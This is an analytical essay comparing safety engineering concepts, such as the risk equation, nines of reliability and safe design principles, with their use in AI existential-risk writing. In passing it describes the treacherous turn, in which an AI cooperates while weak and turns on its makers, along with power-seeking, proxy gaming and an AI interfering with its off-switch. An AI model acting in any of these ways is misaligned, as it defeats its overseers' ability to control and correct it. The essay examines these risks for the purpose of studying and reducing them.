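# System safety concepts in analyses of existential risk from AI

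## Two fields: safety engineering and the study of existential risk from AI

Safety engineering studies how technical systems cause harm and how to design and run them so that they cause less. It developed in dangerous industries such as aviation, chemical production and nuclear power. One branch, system safety, treats the people, organizations and rules around a machine as part of what engineers have to make safe. The study of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a younger field. It examines the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or some other disaster from which humanity would never recover.

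Early authors on AI risk wrote mainly about the goals of a machine. Since about 2021, several researchers in the field have adopted concepts from safety engineering, such as hazards, layers of defense and safety culture. Much of this newer work is by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors.

### The basic terms

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. A hazard is not necessarily a risk, and Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (published online in 2024) gives the example of a shark, which poses no risk as long as nobody goes into the water. The textbook lists a rapidly changing environment among the hazards for AI, because a system may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of its training.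 A hazard with hostile intent, such as a hacker, is called a threat.

Nancy Leveson, the engineer most closely associated with system safety, uses "hazard" more narrowly. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes her definition of a hazard as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to an accident, meaning a loss, if the environment is at its worst. Under this definition, the analyst has to name the loss, work back to the states that the system must never enter, and draw the system's boundary so that the designers have some control over those states. The wide definition requires none of this, so Hendrycks and Mazeika can count a poor safety culture as a "systemic hazard" alongside the dangerous materials in a chemical plant. This is convenient because many worries about AI concern general conditions rather than states that anyone could specify,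 but it loses part of what made the term useful to engineers.

A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can fail, such as a valve leaking or an AI system pursuing the wrong goal. A failure doesn't always cause an accident. A flat tire in a garage, for example, hurts nobody. Accidents can also happen without any component failing. According to Hendrycks, every component of NASA's Mars Polar Lander did what its designers intended, yet the craft crashed in 1999. Sensors on the legs were supposed to detect touchdown and have the software switch off the braking thrusters. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors registered the movement as a landing, and the software cut the thrusters while the craft was still above the surface.

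An existential risk is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The obvious case is extinction, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also include a permanent dystopia. Permanence matters here because engineers learned most of what they know about accidents after they happened, and an existential catastrophe may leave no opportunity to apply such lessons.

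Alignment has no single agreed definition. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarizes it as an AI system having the goals its designers intended. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) call for models that represent and safely optimize human values that are hard to specify. This is more demanding, since designers can intend something that few other people value. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) define alignment in safety engineering terms, as research that makes AI systems less hazardous by working on tendencies such as dishonesty and power-seeking.

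### How engineers explain accidents

Safety engineers have had many accidents to learn from. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the saying that "aviation regulations are written in blood" and give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. Repetition also helps. Hendrycks notes in the textbook that air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators have worked with largely the same processes for decades, so each error could improve the next version of the procedure.

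The lessons engineers draw from an accident depend on their model of how accidents happen. In an event-chain model, an accident is a sequence of events that starts from a root cause, usually a broken part or a human mistake. In a systemic model, it results from interactions among technical, human and organizational factors. Dobbe illustrates the difference with a crash in May 2016, when a Tesla on its "Autopilot" setting drove into a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's first statement described an event chain in which neither the software nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, so neither braked. The company added that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged the errors of both drivers, but it also found that the car's design had let the Tesla's driver disengage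 for long stretches and rely on the automation in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against. The vision system also could not have identified a crossing truck.

The two accounts lead to different remedies. Someone who explains the accident only as a chain of events will tell drivers to pay attention. Under the systemic account, Tesla would have to make prolonged inattention impossible or restrict the feature to roads where a vision system error cannot kill anyone. Dobbe reports Leveson's complaint that event chains focus investigators on technical faults and operator error rather than on the conditions that will produce the next accident.

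Most of the concepts that later reached the literature on AI come from five authors. James Reason, a psychologist, pictured defenses as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes sometimes line up. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued that accidents are inevitable in even the best-managed systems if they are both complex and tightly coupled (so that a small disturbance spreads fast). Todd La Porte, a political scientist, studied "high reliability organizations" such as aircraft carriers, which run hazardous technology with few serious accidents. Jens Rasmussen described responsibility as spread over six levels, from government down to the work itself, and showed how pressures push operations toward the limits of safety. In Leveson's accident model, STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control over the behavior of the whole system.

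These five do not form a single doctrine. Hendrycks classifies the Swiss cheese model as chain-of-events reasoning, which he says safety engineers now largely consider outdated. He also regards the dispute between Perrow's followers and La Porte's as unsettled, since both sides can claim the same evidence. A near miss at a nuclear plant, for example, may show that the organization was lucky or that its precautions worked. Anyone who applies "safety engineering" to another field therefore has to choose which part of it to use.

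### Existential risk as a single technical problem

Before they borrowed from safety engineering, writers on existential risk from AI focused mostly on the technical problem of how people could give a machine more capable than themselves goals whose pursuit they would welcome. They also assumed that a system might cooperate while it was weak and turn against its makers once it was strong enough to succeed, which the field calls a treacherous turn. This made the problem much harder, because a system's good behavior in early tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave later, and people might not get a second chance after the first trial that really mattered. Under these assumptions, it is natural to want a complete solution in advance.

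Hendrycks objects to the phrase "solving the alignment problem" because safety engineers do not usually work toward complete solutions. He points out that people talk of improving capabilities, not of solving the intelligence problem, and says they should likewise talk of reducing risk. He suggests aiming for a negligible probability of existential catastrophe, for instance less than 0.01% per century. In the *Conclusion* on complex systems in the online edition of the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, he contrasts a mathematical puzzle with a "wicked problem", which calls for continuing effort and changes of strategy.

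The change of vocabulary does not remove the second assumption, however. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the remaining risk in ordinary systems is acceptable above a certain level of reliability, whereas an existential failure "cannot be tolerated even once". An engineer may reasonably ask where the experience is supposed to come from.

The picture of the older field also calls for some caution, because much of it comes from people who wanted to change it. Hendrycks writes that earlier attempts to manage existential risk focused narrowly on risks directly from AI systems and relied mainly on technical research. Dobbe, who does not write about existential risk, makes a similar complaint about AI safety in general, citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Yet that paper was already about accidents. It used an imaginary household cleaning robot to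 set out several separate problems, including the difficulty of checking a system's behavior often enough and the change in conditions between training and use. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, the 2016 paper keeps closer to alignment and robustness, while Hendrycks and his co-authors widen "safety" to include monitoring and systemic effects. The single-problem description therefore best fits the more theoretical writing about superhuman machines. The technical papers did consider accidents, but mostly left out the organizations in which accidents happen.

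### The borrowing, 2021 to 2026

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, published in September 2021 by Hendrycks and colleagues from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, divides research on the safety of machine learning (ML) into four areas. It describes three of them in terms of hazards: withstanding them (robustness), identifying them (monitoring), and reducing them in deployment (systemic safety). The fourth area, alignment, concerns steering ML systems. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that high reliability organizations may one day operate such systems. To argue for starting safety work early, they cite a report for the US Department of Defense in which Frola and Miller observed that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions are made early in a system's development.

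In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues expected that engineering methods for software would not carry over to machine learning, just as methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to the new problems of software. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but a trained model runs on numerical weights that nobody can read, and it has no separate modules in which to locate an error.

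One of the four labels, "systemic safety", is also easy to confuse with Leveson's system safety. In 2021 it meant using ML to address wider risks to how ML systems are handled, with cyberattacks as the main example. Hendrycks calls the section "External Safety" in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, and that name is arguably clearer. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) nonetheless adopts all four headings and discusses software security under systemic safety.

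In that newsletter comment, Hendrycks also said that he and his co-authors were writing for the ML research community at large, because the open problems would need thousands of researchers, far more than the group already worried about existential risk could supply. He wanted more than a third of ML researchers to work on safety, and the wider community to treat AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. He thought interesting problems and professional prestige might win these people over, but arguments from the philosophy of alignment would not. He and his co-authors therefore avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's) and left existential risk implicit, or wrote "permanent catastrophe".

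Each topic therefore had two justifications. The one for general readers was that anomaly detection, for example, warns operators of unusual events. Hendrycks told readers of the newsletter that it could also help catch deceptive or rogue AI systems and engineered microorganisms. He also wrote that the authors had used systems theory to motivate "inner optimization", the worry that training may produce a model with a goal-seeking process of its own, because they expected others to find that motivation more convincing. A persuasive concept can still be correct, but the remark is a good reason to ask what each borrowed term contributes besides respectability.

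In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote a series of posts, Pragmatic AI Safety, for readers already concerned with existential risk, whom the first paper had kept in the background. The series combined a view of sociotechnical systems with a rule that safety research should avoid improving models' general capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which supplements the series, is a guide for safety researchers and those who assess their work. In it, Hendrycks and Mazeika criticize the existing literature for "inchoate hazard analysis" and offer definitions, a risk equation and a worksheet that researchers can use to analyze what their own papers contribute to reducing existential risk.

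*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* followed in June 2023. It was written for a general audience, with stories and pictures, and sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The discussion of organizational risks draws most on safety engineering, and it is introduced with the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

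The textbook came out in 2024 (the print edition is dated 2025) with a free online course. Its fourth chapter spends about sixty pages on safety engineering and calls AI safety "a special case" of that discipline. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), claims that understanding AI risk takes several academic disciplines that no single text had yet combined. The book's layout makes that claim harder to assess than it looks. Hendrycks's own rough mapping places organizational risks in the chapter on safety engineering and rogue AIs, the field's oldest concern, in a separate chapter on single AI systems. He adds that the mapping is imperfect and that many of the frameworks cut across it. In 2025 and 2026, safety engineering terms, including "defense in depth", spread to official reports and AI companies' statements.

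Dobbe's chapter, dated January 2022, draws on the same engineering sources but does not deal with existential risk. He takes seven lessons from Leveson and applies them to cases such as predictive policing and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He is extending system safety to a new technology, much as engineers had earlier extended it to software. Researchers can count the victims in such cases, read the court rulings, and use what they learn to improve the next system. Hendrycks and his co-authors apply the same concepts to an accident that has never happened and that nobody could study afterwards.

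People in safety engineering and in the study of existential risk from AI can both use terms such as "hazard" and "defense in depth" without changing how they reason. Combining the fields would require the borrowed concepts to change that reasoning, for instance by leading to a conclusion about AI that nobody could have reached without safety engineering.

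## The risk equation and the nines of reliability

Hendrycks and his co-authors use two quantitative tools: an equation that breaks risk into factors and a scale that measures reliability. Hendrycks and Mazeika write the equation as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and widespread a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how readily it damages them. The owners of a chemical plant that might leak can reduce the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building the plant far from any town, or reduce the workers' vulnerability by giving them protective clothing. A longer version of the equation divides the product by the ability to cope, meaning how well people can recover from an accident.

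Hendrycks's textbook starts from an older formula, probability times severity, and adds the other factors to it:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The sum runs over every hazardous event h. On a wet floor, the slipperiness sets the probability of a fall and the hardness of the floor sets the severity. Exposure rises with the number of people who walk across, and vulnerability depends on how brittle their bones are. Even the two-factor formula guards against the common mistake of judging risk by severity alone. Showing that an AI system could seize critical infrastructure establishes that the harm would be severe, but the risk also depends on how likely the system is to try.

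Hendrycks and Mazeika call their equation "notional" and say the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. The textbook also disclaims mathematical rigor, but adds that reducing any one factor to zero reduces the risk to zero. That is true of multiplication but need not be true of other interactions. The equation is sometimes treated as literal multiplication and sometimes as a loose description, which causes problems later.

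### From flood maps to human extinction

The equation comes from research on natural disasters, where it was first used for numerical calculations. In July 1979 the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) brought experts together in Geneva, partly because its own studies and those of earthquake researchers used the same words in different senses. The meeting's report, *Natural Disasters Vulnerability Analysis*, defines a natural hazard as the probability that a damaging event will occur in a given area within a given period. Vulnerability is the degree of loss that the event would cause, on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). The "elements at risk" are the people, buildings and economic activities in the area. Risk is the expected loss, which planners calculate by multiplying these three quantities.

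Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of occurring each year and would destroy a fifth of the 10,000 houses in its path. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000, or 20 houses a year. Planners could find such numbers in hazard maps and damage surveys, but the experts at Geneva complained that information on vulnerability was scarcer and less reliable than information on hazards. They wanted governments to publish much more about the damage from past disasters.

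Later writers varied the formula. Florida International University's guide *Step 1* traces a version with only hazard and vulnerability to work by Blaikie and colleagues in 1994. *Disaster risk reduction key concepts*, from the aid organization CARE, divides by people's capacity to cope, and PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* gives the same three factors as Hendrycks and Mazeika. According to the review *The Disaster Risk, Global Change, and Sustainability Nexus* (2019), growing interest in vulnerability during the 1980s helped researchers stop treating disasters as acts of God. When Hurricane Mitch killed 18,820 people in Central America in 1998, for example, decades of bad land use had left the land prone to floods and landslides. The review also calls UNDRO's equation a simplification, because risk keeps changing with development and climate and needs regular reassessment.

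Scholars of existential risk adopted the equation before Hendrycks and Mazeika did. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) wrote existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. They credited disaster studies and added in a note that this was not a mathematically valid equation. They wrote that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", and described exposure as the interface between the two. They thought their field paid too much attention to spectacular hazards and too little to the vulnerabilities that might let a modest shock bring down a civilization. They sorted vulnerabilities partly by origin. Some come from inaction, such as the lack of an asteroid defense; some come from what farmers and markets have done, such as dependence on a few staple crops; and some are deliberate, such as nuclear powers keeping missiles ready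 to launch on warning.

Liu and colleagues made an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI belongs in that class, and the equation can't be used to settle the question. Liu and colleagues even list misaligned, "apocalyptic" AI among the intended vulnerabilities, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika would call it a hazard.

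Analyses of existential risk use the equation without numbers, because nobody has damage surveys from earlier extinctions. The equation serves instead as a list of places to intervene. Liu and colleagues made good use of that list when they looked for options that their field had neglected.

### Matching research areas to the factors

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the equation to organize AI safety research. In their scheme, robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure and alignment reduces the hazard. Systemic safety, which deals with the setting around AI systems, reduces all three factors. The textbook keeps most of this scheme but replaces "alignment" with "control", which includes limiting an AI's power as well as changing its tendencies.

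Alignment fits its factor best. Making a model less dishonest or less inclined to seek power is like replacing a toxic chemical with a milder one. The fit isn't perfect, because one technique can lower one factor and raise another. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make AI systems safer. The textbook notes that it also made language models more capable. A model trained this way may misbehave less often but be able to do more damage when it does.

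Whether robustness research reduces vulnerability depends on who or what is at risk. If a hacker attacks a model, the model is at risk, and training it to resist attacks makes it less vulnerable, as the equation requires. But if the model is the hazard, people are at risk, and making the model harder to fool doesn't make them less vulnerable. A system with a harmful goal that works reliably in unfamiliar conditions may even be worse than one that breaks down. The same difficulty arises in the textbook's discussion of "proxy gaming", in which an AI exploits flaws in the measure its designers use to stand for what they want. The textbook suggests reducing vulnerability by making the measure more accurate, which looks more like reducing the hazard. It also suggests depending less on AI, which does reduce people's vulnerability but is not research on robustness.

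The match between monitoring and exposure is the weakest of the four. A river gauge reduces exposure to a flood only if the warning reaches people who can still leave. Similarly, software that detects unusual behavior in an AI system has to set off some response, and Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that it could trigger a fail-safe. Nobody could escape a catastrophe that would reach everyone, so monitoring would have to help by stopping the system, which lowers the probability of an accident rather than anyone's exposure to it. The most direct ways to reduce exposure, such as releasing fewer systems or using them for fewer purposes, have no obvious place among the technical research areas. This gap is strange because the textbook recommends quarantine to reduce exposure to a deadly disease.

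Hendrycks and Mazeika assign systemic safety to every factor in the risk equation, so it can hardly fail to fit. The textbook's examples range from information security that keeps autonomous weapons away from malicious users to better mental health, which might leave fewer people wanting to do harm. This assignment is too broad to show much about how a given project reduces risk, so the case for systemic safety as a research program has to rest on other arguments.

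The scheme is still useful as a checklist. A laboratory that works only on alignment can use it to see that the laboratory has done nothing about exposure. But the scheme is unreliable as a classification, because the same project can fall under different factors depending on what counts as the hazard and who counts as the victim.

### When nobody can recover

The longer version of the equation may not give a finite value for existential risks. Disaster researchers define coping capacity as the ability to face and manage adverse conditions with available skills and resources. It is never quite zero after a flood, because someone survives and rebuilds. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that it may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. Since existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, they conclude from the equation that the risk is "limitlessly great". In the textbook,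 the risk is "astronomically large or infinite".

This result makes the equation useless for choosing between options. Suppose that one plan carries a 10% chance of extinction and another a one-in-a-million chance. As the ability to cope shrinks toward zero, both risks grow without limit, and at zero the division is undefined. A planner who calls both risks infinite has no reason to prefer the safer plan. She also could not make sense of Hendrycks's target of a negligible probability, because the risk would be infinite whether or not a plan met the target. However, no infinity follows if the multiplication sign merely indicates that the factors interact.

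A simple repair is to remove the ability to cope from the denominator and treat the permanent loss as a very large but finite quantity L. Two plans with probabilities p₁ and p₂ of that loss then have expected losses of p₁L and p₂L. L cancels out when we compare them, so the plan with the lower probability is better. People who refuse to put a finite value on extinction can reach the same ranking by comparing the probabilities alone. They still need a value for L, or a rule in its place, to decide how much ordinary benefit to give up for a small reduction in the probability.

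The repair also allows for coping at an earlier stage. Operators who can still isolate a misbehaving system have some ability to cope, and they can improve it. That ability reaches zero only once the loss of control is final.

### What another nine is worth

Once everything depends on the probability of permanent failure, it helps to have a convenient scale for very small probabilities. Engineers often count "nines of reliability". If something succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

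k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% has one nine, 99% has two and 99.99% has four, while 50% has 0.3. If layers of defense fail independently, their nines add up.

The textbook explains the scale with self-driving cars. If a car gets each decision right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the average number of decisions up to and including the first mistake is 1/(1 − p). This equals 10ᵏ for k nines of reliability, so each additional nine multiplies this average by ten. A car with three nines makes its first mistake, on average, at the thousandth decision. Its chance of making at least one mistake is about 1% over ten decisions and about 63% over a thousand.

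Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this reasoning to civilization. They "simplistically" assume that existential catastrophe follows a Poisson process, meaning it occurs at random at a constant average rate, regardless of what has happened before. Each additional nine then multiplies civilization's expected lifetime by ten. If the chance of catastrophe each year is 10%, the expected lifetime is 10 years; at 1% it is 100 years, and at 0.1% it is 1,000. They conclude that adding nines "does not suffer steeply diminishing returns".

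This is right if people face the danger again every year, but wrong if they face it only once. Suppose humanity has to get through a single dangerous transition, after which it is safe. Raising the chance of survival from 90% to 99% adds 9 percentage points, while the next nine, from 99% to 99.9%, adds only 0.9. Both improvements cut the probability of failure tenfold, but the second adds a tenth as much to the expected value of the future. The table also shows a middle case, in which humanity has to get through ten such transitions.

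| Nines | Chance of failure each time | Expected lifetime if the danger recurs every year | Survival of one transition | Survival of ten transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 years | 90% | 35% |
| 2 | 1% | 100 years | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 99.9% | 99% |

Misuse best fits the case of a risk that recurs every year. If people can use AI to help build a biological weapon, new attackers may try every year, even if this year's are stopped. An unending race between developers has the same structure. The treacherous turn better fits the case of a single transition. If the first system that could seize power turns out not to seek it, and then helps to keep later systems under control, most of the danger may have passed. If it does seek power, developers get no second attempt. A series of increasingly capable models that ends in some stable arrangement would resemble the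 case of ten transitions, where the second nine raises the chance of survival by 55 percentage points and the third by only 9.

Even when risk is measured per year, the tenfold gain depends on conditions that Hendrycks and Mazeika leave out. The improvement has to last, because an extra nine that holds for one year reduces only that year's risk. It also has to cover every source of catastrophe. Suppose AI contributes a yearly risk of 1% and everything else contributes 0.5%. The expected lifetime is then about 67 years. Cutting the risk from AI to 0.1% raises it to about 167 years, which is 2.5 times as long rather than ten. The textbook also acknowledges that each improvement generally becomes harder to obtain as reliability approaches 100%.

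Measurement is a bigger problem. To be 95% confident that a system has at least three nines, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, because a system with exactly three nines would get through that many only about 5% of the time. Hendrycks's target of 0.01% per century corresponds to six nines per year. Nobody can run trials of an existential catastrophe, so the number of nines assigned to that risk is a judgment expressed on a logarithmic scale.

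### Reliable systems that are not safe

Leveson's work raises a different objection to treating reliability as a goal of safety research. Dobbe's first lesson is her statement that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Reliability is the probability that a component or system does what its designers specified, whereas safety is the absence of accidents. The trade article *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes the assumption she rejects, that accidents will not occur if nothing fails.

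All the parts of the Mars Polar Lander worked as designed, so it was reliable in this sense, but it was not safe. Dobbe's AI example is predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will happen. Developers can test the model for bias and adjust its outputs until they look fair. But police officers still decide whom to stop, and they may keep making more arrests in neighborhoods they already patrol too heavily. When developers retrain the model on those arrests, the bias returns. Making the model more reliable would not help, because the harm arises from how the model, the officers and the data interact. In *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant recalls a very reliable system with an open password that would give any information to anyone who asked. A language model that correctly answered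 every question, including questions about making a pathogen, would have much the same defect.

A system can also be safe without being reliable. Control Global's *Process Automation Reliability vs. Safety* explains that engineers typically tie a plant's reliability to measures such as the percentage of time its equipment is running. A chemical plant that shut itself down at the slightest irregularity would score badly on that measure even if it never hurt anyone. If the managers made its alarms less sensitive, the plant would run longer but might become more dangerous. Similarly, an AI chess program that loses every game is unreliable but harmless.

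The textbook anticipates part of this objection. It warns that nines measure probability, not severity, so a game-playing program presents far less risk than a self-driving car with the same number of nines. Leveson's point goes further, because an accident can happen even when every decision meets its specification. The count of wrong decisions is then zero, and multiplying it by severity still gives zero.

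The best defense of the nines is to count the existential catastrophe itself as the failure, as Hendrycks and Mazeika do when they calculate the lifetime of a civilization. The probability p then describes the whole system, including its companies and governments, and a system that is reliable in this sense is also safe. Leveson's objection applies in full if success instead means that a component gets a decision right. Her theory is compatible with the system-level measure. An aviation regulator, for example, can count fatal accidents per million flights and still use Leveson's model to explain why a particular aircraft crashed.

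The defense has a drawback, since nobody can count existential catastrophes the way a regulator counts crashes. Dobbe also reports Leveson's view that there may be better ways to understand safety than probabilistic analysis. He argues that a single number tends to combine many dangerous scenarios without describing any of them, so designers don't learn what to guard against. He would rather have them state the conditions the system must maintain and add fail-safes for the errors they should expect. A laboratory's target of "six nines" of existential safety doesn't specify those conditions or fail-safes.

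Leveson's objection does not rule out a more modest use of nines. In *Relationship of reliability and safety*, another discussion on the same mailing list, an engineer remarks that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all possible systems. Showing that reliability does not always bring safety does not settle how much it matters for a particular part. Leveson does not entirely dismiss the older discipline of reliability engineering. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) compares it with system safety and industrial safety engineering, and discusses which kinds of industry each one suits.

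An off-switch for an AI system is a good candidate for the older approach. A switch that works 999 times out of 1,000 is better than one that works nine times out of ten, provided that the operators know when to use it and the AI cannot interfere. Engineers can express the switch's reliability in nines, but they must analyze the wider system to find out whether those two conditions hold.

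## Safe design principles

Many safe design principles do not depend on probability estimates. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars, on average, for each life they saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis could be wrong, with disastrous results. Estimates of existential risk from AI are much less reliable than a naval engineer's, so design principles ought to suit the subject better than nines of reliability do.

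Hendrycks and Mazeika list seven safe design principles in a single paragraph. The textbook covers eight at greater length, and advises designers to include them from the start and apply them to both the AI and the organization around it. Both lists include defense in depth, the use of several layers of protection.

### Principles from engineering and security

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do a critical job. If a car's foot brake fails, the driver can still slow down with the handbrake. The textbook's example for AI is a "moral parliament", in which a system simulates representatives of several moral theories, lets them negotiate and vote, and follows the result. This is an odd example of redundancy because the representatives are there to disagree, not to back each other up. The parliament may prevent extreme decisions, but it does so by compromise. A second AI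 model that checks the work of the first is closer to the engineering idea.

Two of the principles come from security. Separation of duties means that no single person or program controls a whole process. The principle of least privilege means that each has only the access its task requires. The textbook illustrates both with a laboratory that stores two chemicals that explode when mixed. The laboratory keeps them in separate locked cupboards, each controlled by a different person, so that nobody else can get in. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out similar rules for computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they compared the need for two keys to the way a bank protects a safe-deposit box.

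For AI, the textbook suggests dividing complex work among specialized agents instead of giving it all to a general one, and withholding internet connections and administrator rights from systems that don't need them. Security rules are meant for systems that somebody may want to abuse, a risk that valve designers seldom have to consider. These rules suit the study of existential risk because an AI system might itself seek power.

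Developers already use both principles. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that two people had to authorize access to model weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy the enormous files and security staff would have more time to notice. These measures mainly restrain people, whereas OpenAI restrained the AI itself when it launched its coding agent Codex the same month. According to *Introducing Codex*, the agent worked in an isolated environment and had no internet access while it carried out a task. In June, OpenAI let users switch internet access on, though it remained off by default.

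The Codex example also shows a weakness of least privilege. The principle limits an agent to the access its task requires, so a more ambitious task justifies more access. An agent that only edits a file needs little access, but one that runs a company's computer systems needs almost everything an attacker would want. Its designers could grant all of that access without violating the principle.

Loose coupling means leaving enough slack between parts that a failure in one does not spread quickly to the others. Air traffic controllers, for example, schedule extra time between landings on the same runway. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that loose coupling gives operators more control and more time to readjust. An AI system could include a delay or a human decision between one agent's output and the next agent's action. This would lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive. Loose coupling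 may also conflict with separation of duties, because splitting a job among many specialized agents creates more connections through which a mistake can spread.

Transparency means that operators know enough about a system to use it safely. A pilot, for example, has to know how the autopilot works and how to override it. AI transparency researchers try to find out how trained models reach their decisions, partly so that operators can anticipate poor or deceptive decisions.

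Antifragility, unlike the other principles, did not originate in engineering. The textbook takes it from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk and uncertainty, who uses the word for things that grow stronger under stress, as bones do with weight-bearing exercise. An antifragile AI would keep learning after its release and avoid repeating its mistakes. The textbook illustrates the danger of this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations with users, began to post racist and sexist remarks, and was offline after 16 hours. Earlier safety tests also become less informative as a system changes, since they were run on a different version.

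A team that studies its own failures is also antifragile, and this version of the principle is much safer. It resembles incident reporting, which Hansson counts among the generally important safety practices. For existential risk, though, the team would have to learn from smaller accidents that are similar enough to the catastrophe for the lessons to apply.

### How the lists differ

Two engineering lists are useful for comparison. Hansson gives four design principles that he says are generally used in many fields. Two years later, *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four categories. The table gives each list's entries in their original order.

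| AI list, 2022 paper | AI list, textbook | Engineering list, 2006 | Engineering categories, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Redundancy | Inherently safe design | Inherently safe design |
| Defense in depth | Transparency | Safety factors | Safety reserves |
| Transparency | Separation of duties | Negative feedback | Safe fail |
| Least privilege | Least privilege | Multiple independent barriers | Procedural safeguards |
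| Loose coupling | Fail-safes | | |
| Separation of duties | Antifragility | | |
| Fail-safes | Negative feedback | | |
| | Defense in depth | | |

The textbook adds antifragility and negative feedback to the earlier AI list and drops loose coupling, without explaining the changes. The book still covers loose coupling elsewhere. Tight coupling is central to its account of Perrow's theory, and the chapter's closing advice includes loosening the connections within a system. Hendrycks may have moved the idea to where he explains it. Antifragility fits a chapter that ends with a long discussion of rare, extreme events, for which Taleb is again a main source.

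Negative feedback is a doubtful addition to the safe design principles because it overlaps with fail-safes. Hansson uses the term for mechanisms that shut a system down when a device fails or the operator loses control. His examples are the valve that releases steam from an overheated boiler and the "dead man's handle" that stops a train if the driver falls asleep. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives the same two devices as examples of safe fail. The textbook treats fail-safes and negative feedback as separate principles. It explains negative feedback with sweating, which cools the body gradually, but its main examples for AI are disconnecting a system from the internet and resetting it to an earlier version. Those are shutdowns, and therefore fail-safes. A closer counterpart to sweating would be a spending limit that falls automatically as an agent's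 behavior becomes more unusual.

Neither AI list mentions safety reserves. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the maximum load it should ever carry. Hansson explains that this protects against mistakes in the engineers' theory and calculations as well as against heavy traffic and weak steel. Varshney and Alemzadeh adapt the idea to machine learning. Let θ stand for the unknown conditions in which a model will work, R(h, θ) for the expected loss from using model h in those conditions, and R\*(θ) for the lowest loss that a designer could achieve if she knew them. She then chooses the model with the smallest value of

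max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

Suppose the best achievable error rate is 1% in normal conditions and 5% in unusual ones. Model A has error rates of 1% and 20%, and model B has 2% and 8%. If 95% of cases are normal, A makes fewer errors on average (1.95% against 2.3%). But A's error rate is four times the best achievable in unusual conditions, while B's is at most twice the best achievable in either, so a cautious designer chooses B.

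A company building general-purpose AI could keep a safety margin by stopping well below the level of ability at which its tests begin to suggest danger. Bridge engineers know roughly what load will break a beam, but nobody has a comparable figure for such a model. A safety margin alone can also do harm. *Safety*, an online text on machine learning, repeats Leveson's example of a pressurized tank. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas early can make even a thin-walled tank safe.

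### Removing the hazard

Both engineering lists begin with inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard instead of containing it. Hansson calls this a recommended first step. For example, an engineer would use fireproof materials rather than keep flammable ones at a low temperature. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen instead of trying to stop hydrogen from igniting.

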